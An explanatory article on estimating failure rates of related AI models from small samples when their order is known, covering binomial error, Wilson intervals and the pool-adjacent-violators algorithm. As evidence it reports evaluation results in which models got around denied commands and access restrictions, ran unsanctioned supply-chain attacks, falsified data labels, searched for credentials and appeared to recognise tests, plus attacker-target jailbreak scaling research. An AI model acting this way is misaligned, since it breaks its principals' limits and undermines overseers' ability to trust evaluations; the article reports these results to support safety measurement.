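# Estimating failure rates of related AI models from small samples when their order is known

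## The problem of several models and few test runs

Order-restricted estimation is the branch of statistics for estimating several unknown quantities when the investigator knows, or believes, their ranking before looking at the data. Evaluators of AI systems are often in this position when they test related models, such as successive versions or one model with and without a safety measure. They count how often each model fails, and they have some reason to expect certain models to fail less than others. They usually have only a few dozen runs per model, so the observed failure rates are noisy and frequently contradict the expected ranking.

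Two kinds of method use what the models have in common. Isotonic estimation replaces the observed rates with the closest set of rates that fits the known ranking. Shrinkage moves every observed rate part of the way towards a common value. Both give biased estimates, and whether the bias is worth accepting depends on how much error the observed rates contain.

### Failure rates and the binomial distribution

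The failure rate of a model, p, is the probability that it fails on one run drawn from a stated set of tasks. An evaluator who makes n runs and sees X failures has the raw rate X/n. Suppose that every run fails with the same probability p and that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances of any other. Then X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

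where C(n, x) is the number of ways to place x failures among n runs. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use the same distribution for repeated runs on a single prompt.

A single run counts as 1 if the model fails, which happens with probability p, and as 0 otherwise, so it has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Means and variances add over independent runs, so the number of failures in n runs has mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the raw rate, which has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. The raw rate is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole test it averages out to the true rate. Its standard error, or typical distance from the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 10% and 40 runs, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, nearly half the true rate, and halving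 this error takes four times as many runs.

Independence is easy to lose. Forty runs fit the binomial model if the evaluator draws a fresh task at random for each. They don't if the evaluator takes eight tasks and repeats each one five times, because a task that defeats a model once tends to defeat it again. The intraclass correlation measures this tendency, as the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports values of roughly 0.70 to 0.77 across seven models, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found a median of about 0.75 in a separate collection of benchmark runs. With m repeats per task, the variance of the raw rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation. Five repeats at 0.75 give a factor of 4, so those 40 runs are worth about ten independent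 ones as evidence about the wider set of tasks. (If the eight tasks are all the evaluator cares about, repeating them does no such harm.)

### Five models with 40 runs each

Suppose an evaluator tests five models 40 times each, using a new task for every test, and believes their failure rates are ordered p1 ≤ p2 ≤ p3 ≤ p4 ≤ p5. The models fail 0, 5, 3, 1 and 8 times, so their raw failure rates are 0%, 12.5%, 7.5%, 2.5% and 20%. Three of the ten pairs contradict the believed order, because model 2 failed more often than models 3 and 4, and model 3 failed more often than model 4.

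Model 1 looks perfect, but a model with failure rate p gets through 40 runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. For a model that fails once in twenty runs, that probability is still 13%. It drops to 5% only when p reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7.2%. This is the 95% upper limit after zero failures in 40 runs, where an upper limit is a value, calculated from the data, that the true rate exceeds in at most 5% of repeated samples. (Pooling the runs of several models can lower the limit, under conditions that depend on the order.)

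Small samples also make comparisons between models unreliable. Suppose two models have true failure rates of 5% and 10%, and each is run 40 times. The second model has on average two more failures than the first, and the standard deviation of the difference is 2.35. An exact binomial calculation gives a 13.9% chance that the raw rates are in the wrong order and a 12.2% chance of a tie, so the chance of the right order is only 74%, even though one model fails twice as often as the other. A normal approximation with continuity correction gives nearly the same chance of a wrong order, 14%. By that approximation, the evaluator would need about 280 runs of each model to reduce this chance to 1%. One pair of raw rates out of order is therefore weak evidence against a ranking that the evaluator had good reason to believe.

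### The error bars in common use

Most evaluations that report an error bar use the raw rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and calculate the standard error using the raw rate in place of the unknown p. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of many independent observations approximately normal. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927, keeps p in the standard error. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the raw rate, where the standard error is calculated from that value of p. The two intervals for each of the five models are as follows.

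| Model | Failures in 40 | Raw rate | Usual 95% bar | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 2 | 5 | 12.5% | 2.3% to 22.7% | 5.5% to 26.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5% | −0.7% to 15.7% | 2.6% to 19.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5% | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| 5 | 8 | 20% | 7.6% to 32.4% | 10.5% to 34.8% |

The usual bar for model 1 has no width at all, and two of the others extend below zero. (Model 1's Wilson interval ends at 8.8% rather than 7.2% because a two-sided 95% interval allows an error of only 2.5% on each side.)

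These are examples of a more general failure, which is that the usual 95% bars contain the truth less than 95% of the time on small samples. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known true accuracies, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The usual bars contained the truth 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes. Arawjo's simulations used twelve fixed true rates between 2% and 98%, with more weight near the ends. There the usual bars contained the truth in 69.1% of samples at 15 items, 80.3% at 30, 87.5% at 50 and 91.3% at 100, while the Wilson interval stayed between 94.6% and 96.0%. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data to imitate repeated testing, did no better than the usual bars. On small samples drawn from real benchmark results, the usual bars came closer to 95%, containing the truth in 84.9% of samples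 at 15 items and 94.9% at 100.

Averaging coverage over many true rates makes the usual error bar look more reliable than it is at low failure rates, where safety evaluators most need it. If a model's true rate is 2%, 45% of 40-run samples contain no failures, and each of those gives a zero-width bar that misses the true rate. An exact binomial calculation shows that the nominal 95% bar then contains the true rate in 55% of samples.

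Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, or Bayesian ones from a uniform prior, which assumes at the start that every value of p is equally plausible. They consider the exact Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. In Arawjo's simulations it contained the true value 97.6% of the time on average, and at least 95% of the time in every setting. For a claim that a model is safe, an interval that is too wide seems better than one that is too narrow. The 7.2% limit above comes from the one-sided version of the same method. Yet in a survey that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

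A well-calibrated interval shows how noisy an estimate is but does not reduce the noise. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators not to declare a winner while two models' intervals overlap. Under that rule, the Wilson intervals in the table separate only one pair, models 1 and 5.

### Why evaluators do not simply run more tests

An agentic run, in which a model works through a long task with tools, can take a lot of time and computation. Kher and colleagues tested one agent on 15 household tasks in a text simulation and another on 27 web-research questions. They chose each new prompt where uncertainty was greatest. This took 43–44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly to estimate the number of tasks on which an agent's success rate exceeds a set threshold. That saving makes 40 runs equivalent to about 70 evenly spread ones, but reliably ordering two models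 with failure rates of 5% and 10% takes hundreds.

Public benchmarks are often just as small. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, five of which have between 33 and 65 tasks. The number of models is large by comparison. One software benchmark has 24 models on 50 tasks, and the whole leaderboard has 54 models, in part because the same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two. Every new version or setting needs its own runs, so a testing budget that seems ample for one model leaves few runs for each model in a family.

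Human labour also adds to the cost of testing. Bowyer and colleagues cite a contract-reading dataset of 510 documents, which law students labelled and attorneys reviewed at an estimated cost of about $2 million. Grading answers costs money too, and many evaluators now use another language model to do it. But correcting that model's bias requires human labels. Arawjo's demonstration, for example, compares three models on 80 items each, with 25 human labels for calibration.

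Larger tests are still noisy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software tasks. The score from a single pass over the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. Hariri and colleagues repeated mathematics competitions up to 80 times with eleven models, and the ranking reached its final order only after about 27 passes on average in one competition and 44 in another.

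The binomial formula doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy and colleagues found that a model's rank depends heavily on its scaffold. Where having too few scaffolds is the main source of uncertainty, adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. A failure rate estimated with one scaffold applies to that combination of model and scaffold, and the standard error of any broader claim is at least √(p(1 − p)/n).

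The remaining option is to use more information. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit statistical models of benchmark results. Hariri and colleagues suggest using an older version's results as prior evidence about a newer one, or a base model's results as evidence about its fine-tuned descendant. A ranking provides less information than such results, because it doesn't show how high any of the rates are or how far apart they lie.

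### Bias, variance and risk

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate. To compare two of them, a statistician fixes a loss, here the squared error (T − p)², where T is the estimate. The risk of an estimator is its expected loss at a given true rate. Splitting the error into two parts shows where risk comes from:

T − p = (T − E[T]) + (E[T] − p)

The first part is the scatter of the estimate around its own average, E[T]. The second is the bias, the distance of that average from the truth. Squaring and averaging makes the cross term vanish, because the scatter averages zero, and leaves

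risk = variance + bias²

The raw rate is unbiased, so its risk equals its variance, p(1 − p)/n. A biased estimator has lower risk than the raw rate if it reduces the variance by more than its squared bias.

A crude rule is enough to show this. Suppose the evaluator reports the midpoint between the raw rate and 10%, whatever the data. Halving the raw rate's deviations divides the variance by four, and the bias is half the distance from p to 10%. With 40 runs per model, and in squared percentage points (rounded), four models with different true rates would have these risks:

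| True rate | Raw rate: risk | Midpoint: variance | Midpoint: squared bias | Midpoint: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.90 | 1.23 | 16.00 | 17.23 |
| 5% | 11.88 | 2.97 | 6.25 | 9.22 |
| 10% | 22.50 | 5.63 | 0 | 5.63 |
| 20% | 40.00 | 10.00 | 25.00 | 35.00 |
| Total | 79.28 | 19.82 | 47.25 | 67.07 |

At a true rate of 5%, the biased rule has a risk of 9.22, compared with 11.88 for the other rule. Its risk is lower for true rates between about 4.4% and 21.2% and higher everywhere else.

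One estimator dominates another if its risk is no higher at any allowed true values and lower at some. An estimator that no other dominates is admissible. Neither rule in the table dominates the other, and the midpoint rule could never dominate the raw rate over all values of p, because the raw rate is always exactly right when the true rate is zero. For a single model whose p can be anything between 0 and 1, the raw rate is admissible. But admissibility is a weak recommendation, because another estimator can still be better wherever the true rate is likely to be. The Bayesian estimate of Hariri and colleagues is of this kind. It minimises squared error averaged over a prior, with no guarantee for each value of p.

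Whether an estimator is admissible depends on which rates are allowed. If the evaluator knew that p lay between 5% and 20%, the midpoint rule would dominate the raw rate, making the raw rate inadmissible. Knowing the order of the five models' rates has a similar effect. It excludes most combinations of rates, although it doesn't bound any single rate, and an estimator no longer has to do well on the excluded combinations.

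With several models, "lower risk" can refer to the total risk, which is the sum of the risks over all the models, or to the individual risk for one of them. In the table, the midpoint rule lowers the total risk by 15%, from 79.28 to 67.07. But for the model with a true rate of 2%, it multiplies the risk by three and a half, and the estimate averages 6%. An evaluator who wants an accurate picture of the whole family may accept this, but one who has to decide whether to release that particular model should not. A theorem about total risk doesn't rule out such an increase, because the risk for any one model can rise as long as the risks for the others fall by more in total.

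## What it means to know the order of failure rates

Knowing the order of several failure rates means knowing, for some or all pairs of models, which model's true rate is at least as high as the other's. Ties are allowed, so the assumption that a safety measure doesn't raise the failure rate still holds if the measure has no effect. The order applies to the true rates, so the five models with 40 runs each may well satisfy the assumed order even though their raw rates don't.

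### Simple, partial and tree orders

A simple order ranks every model by failure rate, p1 ≤ p2 ≤ ... ≤ pk. An evaluator might assume a simple order for five successive versions of a model, with the newest as model 1, if each version had more safety training than the one before. This order contains ten pairwise inequalities, but the four between neighbouring models imply the other six.

A partial order specifies how some pairs of failure rates are ordered, but not others. Suppose an evaluator tests an old and a new model, each with and without an output filter, and believes that the new training and the filter both reduce failures. Let p1 be the failure rate of the new model with the filter, p2 that of the new model without it, p3 that of the old model with it, and p4 that of the old model without it. Then p1 ≤ p2 ≤ p4 and p1 ≤ p3 ≤ p4. The order of p2 and p3 remains unknown because it depends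 on whether the training or the filter prevents more failures.

A tree order ranks one baseline model against several others but doesn't rank the others against each other. For example, a company might adapt a safety-trained model for four customers, and an evaluator might suspect that each adaptation makes the model slightly less safe. If the original is model 1, the order is p1 ≤ p2, p1 ≤ p3, p1 ≤ p4 and p1 ≤ p5. The baseline can also have the highest failure rate, as when an evaluator tests an unprotected model and then adds each of four safeguards to it separately.

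Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. A simple order allows one of these rankings, and a tree order allows 24. A tree order therefore gives less information but is less likely to be wrong. An evaluator who has good reasons for the order of only some pairs of models should assume a partial order that leaves the other pairs unordered.

### Orders that hold by construction

Some orders follow from logic alone. If every run that fails under condition A would also fail under condition B, the failure rate under A can't exceed the rate under B. Three common cases have this form:

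- A filter blocks some outputs and does nothing else. A run then fails with the filter only if it would have failed without it and the filter missed the failure.
- An attacker gets more attempts per task, and the model fails if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which rises with n.
- The evaluator loosens the definition of failure. Severe failures are a subset of all failures, so they can't be more common.

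The argument for the filter assumes that a model gives a single answer, but an agent continues its task after being blocked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of what a model does after a second model denies one of its commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. In a similar test where the barrier came from the environment, such as an access-denied error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another route in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. If a filter blocks a harmless command and the model responds with a harmful workaround, the filter has turned a good run into a failure. Users may also react, by rephrasing blocked requests or by checking outputs less carefully because they trust the filter. A test with fixed prompts doesn't capture these reactions, so an order that holds in the test may not hold in use.

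More attempts raise the failure rate only if each attempt is as good as it would have been alone. An evaluator who divides a fixed time budget among more attempts makes each one shorter, so the argument no longer applies. If failure means not completing the task, more attempts lower the failure rate instead.

Definitions of failure can look nested when they aren't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) divides such an attack into stages, and influencing a human reviewer comes just before delivering the malicious code. For some models, more runs reached the delivery stage than the reviewer stage, because a run can skip the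 reviewer. An evaluator who assumed that every later stage must be rarer would have put the rates of these two stages in the wrong order for those models.

A model can ignore an instruction, so the claim that adding one reduces failures rests on evidence, not on logic as it would for a filter. OpenAI tested four models in simulated office work, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, the overall rate of misaligned outcomes fell for all four, from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The results also cover seven separate kinds of misconduct, and of the 28 rates across the four models, 20 fell, five stayed the same and three rose by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. Rises that small may be noise, since even with 1,000 runs a rate of 4% has a standard error of 0.6 points.

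### Nested definitions scored on the same runs

Suppose an evaluator grades 40 runs and finds seven failures, three of them severe. Every severe failure is also a failure, so severe failures can't outnumber all failures in any sample. The raw rates are therefore already in the known order, so imposing that order with an isotonic estimate doesn't change them.

The constraint can help only when the samples are separate. Suppose the evaluator looks for severe failures in one set of 40 runs and for all failures in another 40, and the true rates are 5% and 10%. The two counts are independent, so they come out in the wrong order with probability 13.9%, the same as for two different models with those rates. If the evaluator has kept the transcripts, however, grading all 80 runs by both definitions is better than applying the constraint, because it halves the variance of both estimates.

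The same reasoning applies to filters and repeated attempts. An evaluator can pass saved outputs through a filter afterwards, or count only the first of 15 recorded attempts, and the counts will be in order automatically. Separate samples are unavoidable when the safeguard interacts with the model during the run, which is also when the logical argument for the order is weakest. (If nested counts from the same runs come out in the wrong order, the cause is inconsistent grading, and the evaluator should correct the grades.)

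An order also adds nothing if the evaluator takes it from the same data used to estimate the rates. Ranking the five models by their raw rates and then requiring the estimates to follow that ranking returns the raw rates unchanged. The order has to come from another source, such as earlier tests, other tasks or knowledge of how the developer built the models.

### Regularities across many models

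Model size, general capability and the amount of safety training can all suggest an order. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for one such pattern. In the study, one language model, the attacker, tried to make another, the target, comply with harmful requests. The researchers tested more than 600 attacker–target pairs, with 29 targets, on 50 requests and allowed up to 25 attempts per request. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam.

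More capable targets were harder to break. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell along an S-shaped curve as the target's exam score rose, with an R² of 0.83, meaning that the curve accounted for 83% of the variance between targets. For individual targets, Panfilov and colleagues modelled the attack success rate s as

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k × gap + b

where the gap is the attacker's exam score minus the target's, after the same logarithmic transformation of both. The median line across targets had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. On that line, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests, and one that is weaker by a gap of 1 succeeds on about 7%.

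The R² of 0.83 excludes four early models in Meta's Llama series. They resisted attack much better than their capability would suggest, probably because of how Meta had trained them for safety, and later Llama models returned to the general trend. The amount of safety training might therefore give a better order than capability, but developers rarely disclose it. Even without these four models, the scatter around the curve means two targets with similar scores may be in either order. The study supports a partial order, which ranks models that are far apart in capability and leaves close pairs unranked. Its newest targets date from the first half of 2025.

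Whether more capable models fail more or less often depends on the kind of failure. Some failures take skill, and a weak model may avoid them only because it can't carry them out. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports AISI's results on a simulated attack on a company network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that were not cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. (A setup error gave both Astra models more initial access than AISI intended.) The models were doing what the testers had asked in a test of ability, but if an evaluator counts completed attacks as failures, higher capability can raise the failure rate.

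Within one model family, failure rates may neither rise nor fall consistently with capability. On a professional health benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored 55.7 (Luna), 57.7 (Terra) and 60.5 (Sol). Their rates of misaligned outcomes in OpenAI's simulated office work were 19.7%, 13.5% and 18.8%, so Terra, the middle model, had the lowest rate. Assuming that failures fall with capability would put Terra and Sol in the wrong order, and assuming that they rise would give Luna the lowest rate when it had the highest.

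Around 2022, researchers collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern they called inverse scaling. On some of those tasks, even larger models later did better again. These results are a reason to check any order based on size, but the models tested are now several generations old, so the results are not evidence about a particular pair of current models.

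### Average rates and single tasks

One model can fail less often than another on average over a set of tasks but more often on some of those tasks. Suppose model A fails on 2% of coding tasks and 10% of browsing tasks, and model B fails on 6% and 8%. With equal numbers of both kinds, A averages 6% and B averages 7%. If three quarters of the tasks involve browsing, A averages 8% and B averages 7.5%, so the order reverses even though neither model has changed.

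An order that holds on every task also holds for every mix of tasks, so an order by construction carries over from one test set to another if its conditions are met. An order seen only in averages may be specific to the mix of tasks that was averaged. The evaluator can still use it to estimate average rates, provided that the tasks for every model are drawn from the mix for which the order holds. But it may not hold for each type of task, which matters if the evaluator splits the results by type and imposes the same order on each part.

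In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often single tasks break an order that holds on average, using six public benchmarks. They tested a set of six models from the Qwen3 family, another six from the Qwen2.5 family, and six from a mixture of families. They ranked the models in each set by average performance on the benchmark and collected 20 responses from each model to every question. For each question, they found the rates of correct answers that best explained the responses without ever decreasing from the weakest model to the strongest, and measured how much worse this fit was than that of the raw rates. They flagged a question if chance alone would produce a difference that large at most 5% of the time.

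| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |

If every question followed the order, the test would flag at most about 5% of them. Two of the 18 results are that low. About half of the graduate science questions contradict the order, even though the order comes from the models' averages on those same questions. Across the six benchmarks, the test flags an average of 31% of questions when families are mixed, compared with 25% for Qwen3 and 22% for Qwen2.5. This favours assuming an order within a family but not across developers.

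Some of these reversals come from bad questions. If the answer key is wrong, a stronger model that answers correctly scores lower. Hu and colleagues inspected flagged items and found faulty content and scoring. But 20 responses per model are too few to detect small reversals, so the table probably omits some real ones.

### The belief that a newer model is safer

Many evaluators would expect a new version of a model to fail less often than the old one, and there is some evidence for this. In December 2025, AISI's testers found that the time they needed to get around all of a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement but adds that protection still varies between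 companies.

In AISI's later tests of OpenAI models, the newest model failed most and the oldest least, the reverse of the assumed order. Souly and colleagues placed models in simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be open by accident. They measured how often the models attacked software projects outside the exercise without being asked to. They wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 was run on fewer scenarios.

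Noise can't explain the gap between the two newer models. With about 500 runs each, the difference of 22.9 percentage points has a standard error of 2.3 points if the runs are independent. Five runs of one scenario are not independent, but an intraclass correlation of 0.75, as Arawjo found in benchmark data, would only double the standard error, and the difference would still be about five standard errors. The choice of scenarios doesn't explain the gap either. Ten of them had drawn the most misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra in early testing, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but Astra attacked in only 26 of its 50 runs on those ten. In at least 120 of its other 450 runs, or 27%, it went as far as trying to deliver the code.

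The result still applies only to a particular test. AISI switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses to block such attacks in deployment. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's report, includes an AISI count of the same kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI had made the simulation more realistic by the time of its own report. The wording of the task also affects the rate. On the ten selected scenarios, adding one line that said anything not listed was out of scope reduced Astra's attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

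OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order, as did one by Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacking a planted target outside a very hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: getting around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
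| OpenAI: misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour in internal coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo Research: falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

The tests in the first two rows both measure whether a model stays within its assigned target when a cyber task is too hard, yet the order of the two models reverses between them. "Newer is safer" is therefore too broad a claim to use as a constraint, even for one pair of models and one type of misconduct. The order also varies within the coding tasks, where Astra received fewer flags than Sol for both minor and serious misbehaviour, but OpenAI's monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials.

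Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret. In the coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may fail more often in use than it did in the test. For this reason, Apollo Research considered the low rates it measured weak evidence. Awareness could also have raised Astra's rate in the AISI test, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may treat an attack as harmless. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the behaviour.

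Failure rates also fell between versions of Anthropic's models, and the same doubt applies. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reconstructed a real incident from July 2026, in which Mythos 5 had attacked an outside software project during an AISI test. They let seven models continue the task in a simulation. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack, even in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. The newer Opus 5.5 never did, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which may account for part of the improvement. GPT-5.5 also attacked frequently in this simulation, although it had never done so in the AISI test of 100 scenarios.

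A reversal as large as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is at least easy to notice. With true failure rates of 6.3% for Sol and 29.2% for Astra, Astra would fail more often in over 99% of comparisons using 40 independent runs of each model. But an evaluator who imposed the expected order without first looking at the raw rates would pull the two estimates together and hide the increase.

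## How the order-restricted estimate is computed

The isotonic estimate is the set of failure rates closest to the raw rates among all sets that respect the assumed order. Suppose model i fails in aᵢ of its nᵢ runs, so that its raw rate is xᵢ = aᵢ/nᵢ. For a simple order, the estimate consists of the values q1, ..., qk that minimise

Σ nᵢ(xᵢ − qᵢ)², subject to q1 ≤ q2 ≤ ... ≤ qk

The weights nᵢ put a larger penalty on changing a rate that is based on more runs. If the raw rates are already in order, the minimum is zero and the estimate equals the raw rates.

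In the five-model example, every model has 40 runs, so failure counts can replace rates. The observed counts are 0, 5, 3, 1 and 8. Sorting them into 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8 would satisfy the order, but the squared distance from the data would be 4² + 4² = 32. The isotonic estimate corresponds to 0, 3, 3, 3 and 8 failures, and its squared distance is 2² + 2² = 8.

### Pooling neighbours that are out of order

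The usual way to find these values is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Find two neighbouring models whose rates are in the wrong order.
2. Combine their runs into a block, and give both models the block's pooled rate, which is its total failures divided by its total runs.
3. Treat the block as a single model and repeat until all the rates are in order.

For the five models, with counts expressed per 40 runs, it takes two poolings:

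| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed failures | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| After pooling models 2 and 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| After adding model 4 to the block | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Isotonic estimate | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 20% |

Models 2 and 3 together have 8 failures in 80 runs, an average of 4 each. Model 4 has only 1 failure, so it joins the block, which then has 9 failures in 120 runs, an average of 3 per model. Pooling models 3 and 4 first gives an average of 2 each, and adding model 2 brings it to the same 3. With a simple order, the sequence of poolings never affects the result.

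Pooling is right because, when x2 > x3, any rates with q2 < q3 can be improved. If q2 is below x2, raising it slightly brings it closer to x2 without breaking the order. Otherwise q3 must be above x3, and lowering it slightly brings it closer to x3. The best rates must therefore have q2 = q3. If both models have rate q, their terms in the sum equal (n2 + n3)(x̄ − q)² plus a constant, where x̄ is their pooled rate. Apart from the constant, this is the term for one model with all their runs, so the same argument applies to the shorter list.

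Pooling redistributes failures among the models in a block but doesn't change the total. The five models have 17 failures before and after pooling, and their average rate stays at 8.5%. Using the order therefore can't make the family as a whole look safer or more dangerous.

### The same answer from maximum likelihood

Another way to choose the rates is by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values that make the observed data most probable. For independent binomial samples, this amounts to maximising

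Σ [aᵢ ln qᵢ + (nᵢ − aᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

under the same order. The slope of model i's term is nᵢ(xᵢ − qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)), which is positive when qᵢ is below the raw rate and negative when it is above. Moving qᵢ towards xᵢ therefore always improves the fit, just as it does with squared distance, and the argument for pooling needs nothing more. When two models share a rate, their failures and successes simply add, so they again act as one model. Both problems lead to the same poolings and the same answer. In the five-model example, the isotonic rates make the observed counts about 200 times as probable as the sorted rates do.

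Several statisticians found this solution independently in the 1950s. *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information* (Ayer, Brunk and colleagues, 1955) proved that pooling gives the maximum likelihood estimates for binomial samples with a simple order. *Maximum Likelihood Estimates of Monotone Parameters* (Brunk, 1955) covered partial orders and a wider family of distributions that includes the normal and the Poisson. In Amsterdam, van Eeden solved the binomial problem for both simple and partial orders in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Ordered Probabilities* (1956). She recalls in *Estimation in Restricted Parameter Spaces* that her work grew out of a consulting question. A client needed to estimate two probabilities whose order was known, and was advised to keep the raw rates if they were in order and to pool them if they weren't.

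An inequality in the 1955 paper by Ayer and colleagues implies that, for binomial samples, these estimates also minimise the weighted sum of squares above. Van Eeden extended the inequality to partial orders and several other distributions in *A Least Squares Inequality for Maximum Likelihood Estimates of Ordered Parameters* (1957). The proof requires the pooled estimate to be a weighted average of the separate ones, so it doesn't cover, for example, a uniform distribution between zero and an unknown maximum, where the pooled estimate is the largest observation.

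The choice of distance matters even less than this equivalence suggests. Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel (2019), in *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem*, explain that the same rates minimise every Bregman loss. This class contains all the losses for which the mean is the best single prediction, including squared error. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*, reached the matching result for yes-or-no outcomes while studying how to calibrate classifiers. An evaluator who has settled on an order therefore has no further choice of loss to make when fitting the rates. This wouldn't be true of an assumption that failure rates rise to a peak and then fall. Jordan and colleagues give an example with four data points in which the best fit of that shape depends on the loss. (All these results concern distance from the data. Whether the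 estimate is also closer to the true rates depends on whether the order is correct.)

### The min-max formula

The algorithm has an equivalent formula, which van Eeden (1957), in *Note on Two Methods for Estimating Ordered Parameters of Probability Distributions*, credits to Ayer and colleagues. The estimate for model i is

q̂ᵢ = max over r ≤ i of [ min over s ≥ i of (aᵣ + ... + aₛ) / (nᵣ + ... + nₛ) ]

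The fraction is the pooled rate of all the models from r to s, a block that always includes model i. For each possible starting model r, find the end point s that gives the lowest pooled rate. The estimate is the highest of these lowest rates. For model 3 in the example, the pooled rates are:

| Block starts at | Ends at model 3 | Ends at model 4 | Ends at model 5 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
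| Model 1 | 6.7% | 5.6% | 8.5% | 5.6% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 7.5% | 10.6% | 7.5% |
| Model 3 | 7.5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The highest value in the last column is 7.5%, from the block of models 2 to 4 that the algorithm found.

Every block containing model 1 must start there, so model 1's estimate is the lowest pooled rate among those blocks. One of them is model 1 alone, so the estimate can't exceed model 1's raw rate. Similarly, every block containing model k must end there, so model k's estimate is the highest pooled rate among those blocks and can't fall below its raw rate. Estimates for the models in between can be higher or lower than their raw rates. For example, model 2's falls from 12.5% to 7.5%, and model 4's rises from 2.5% to 7.5%.

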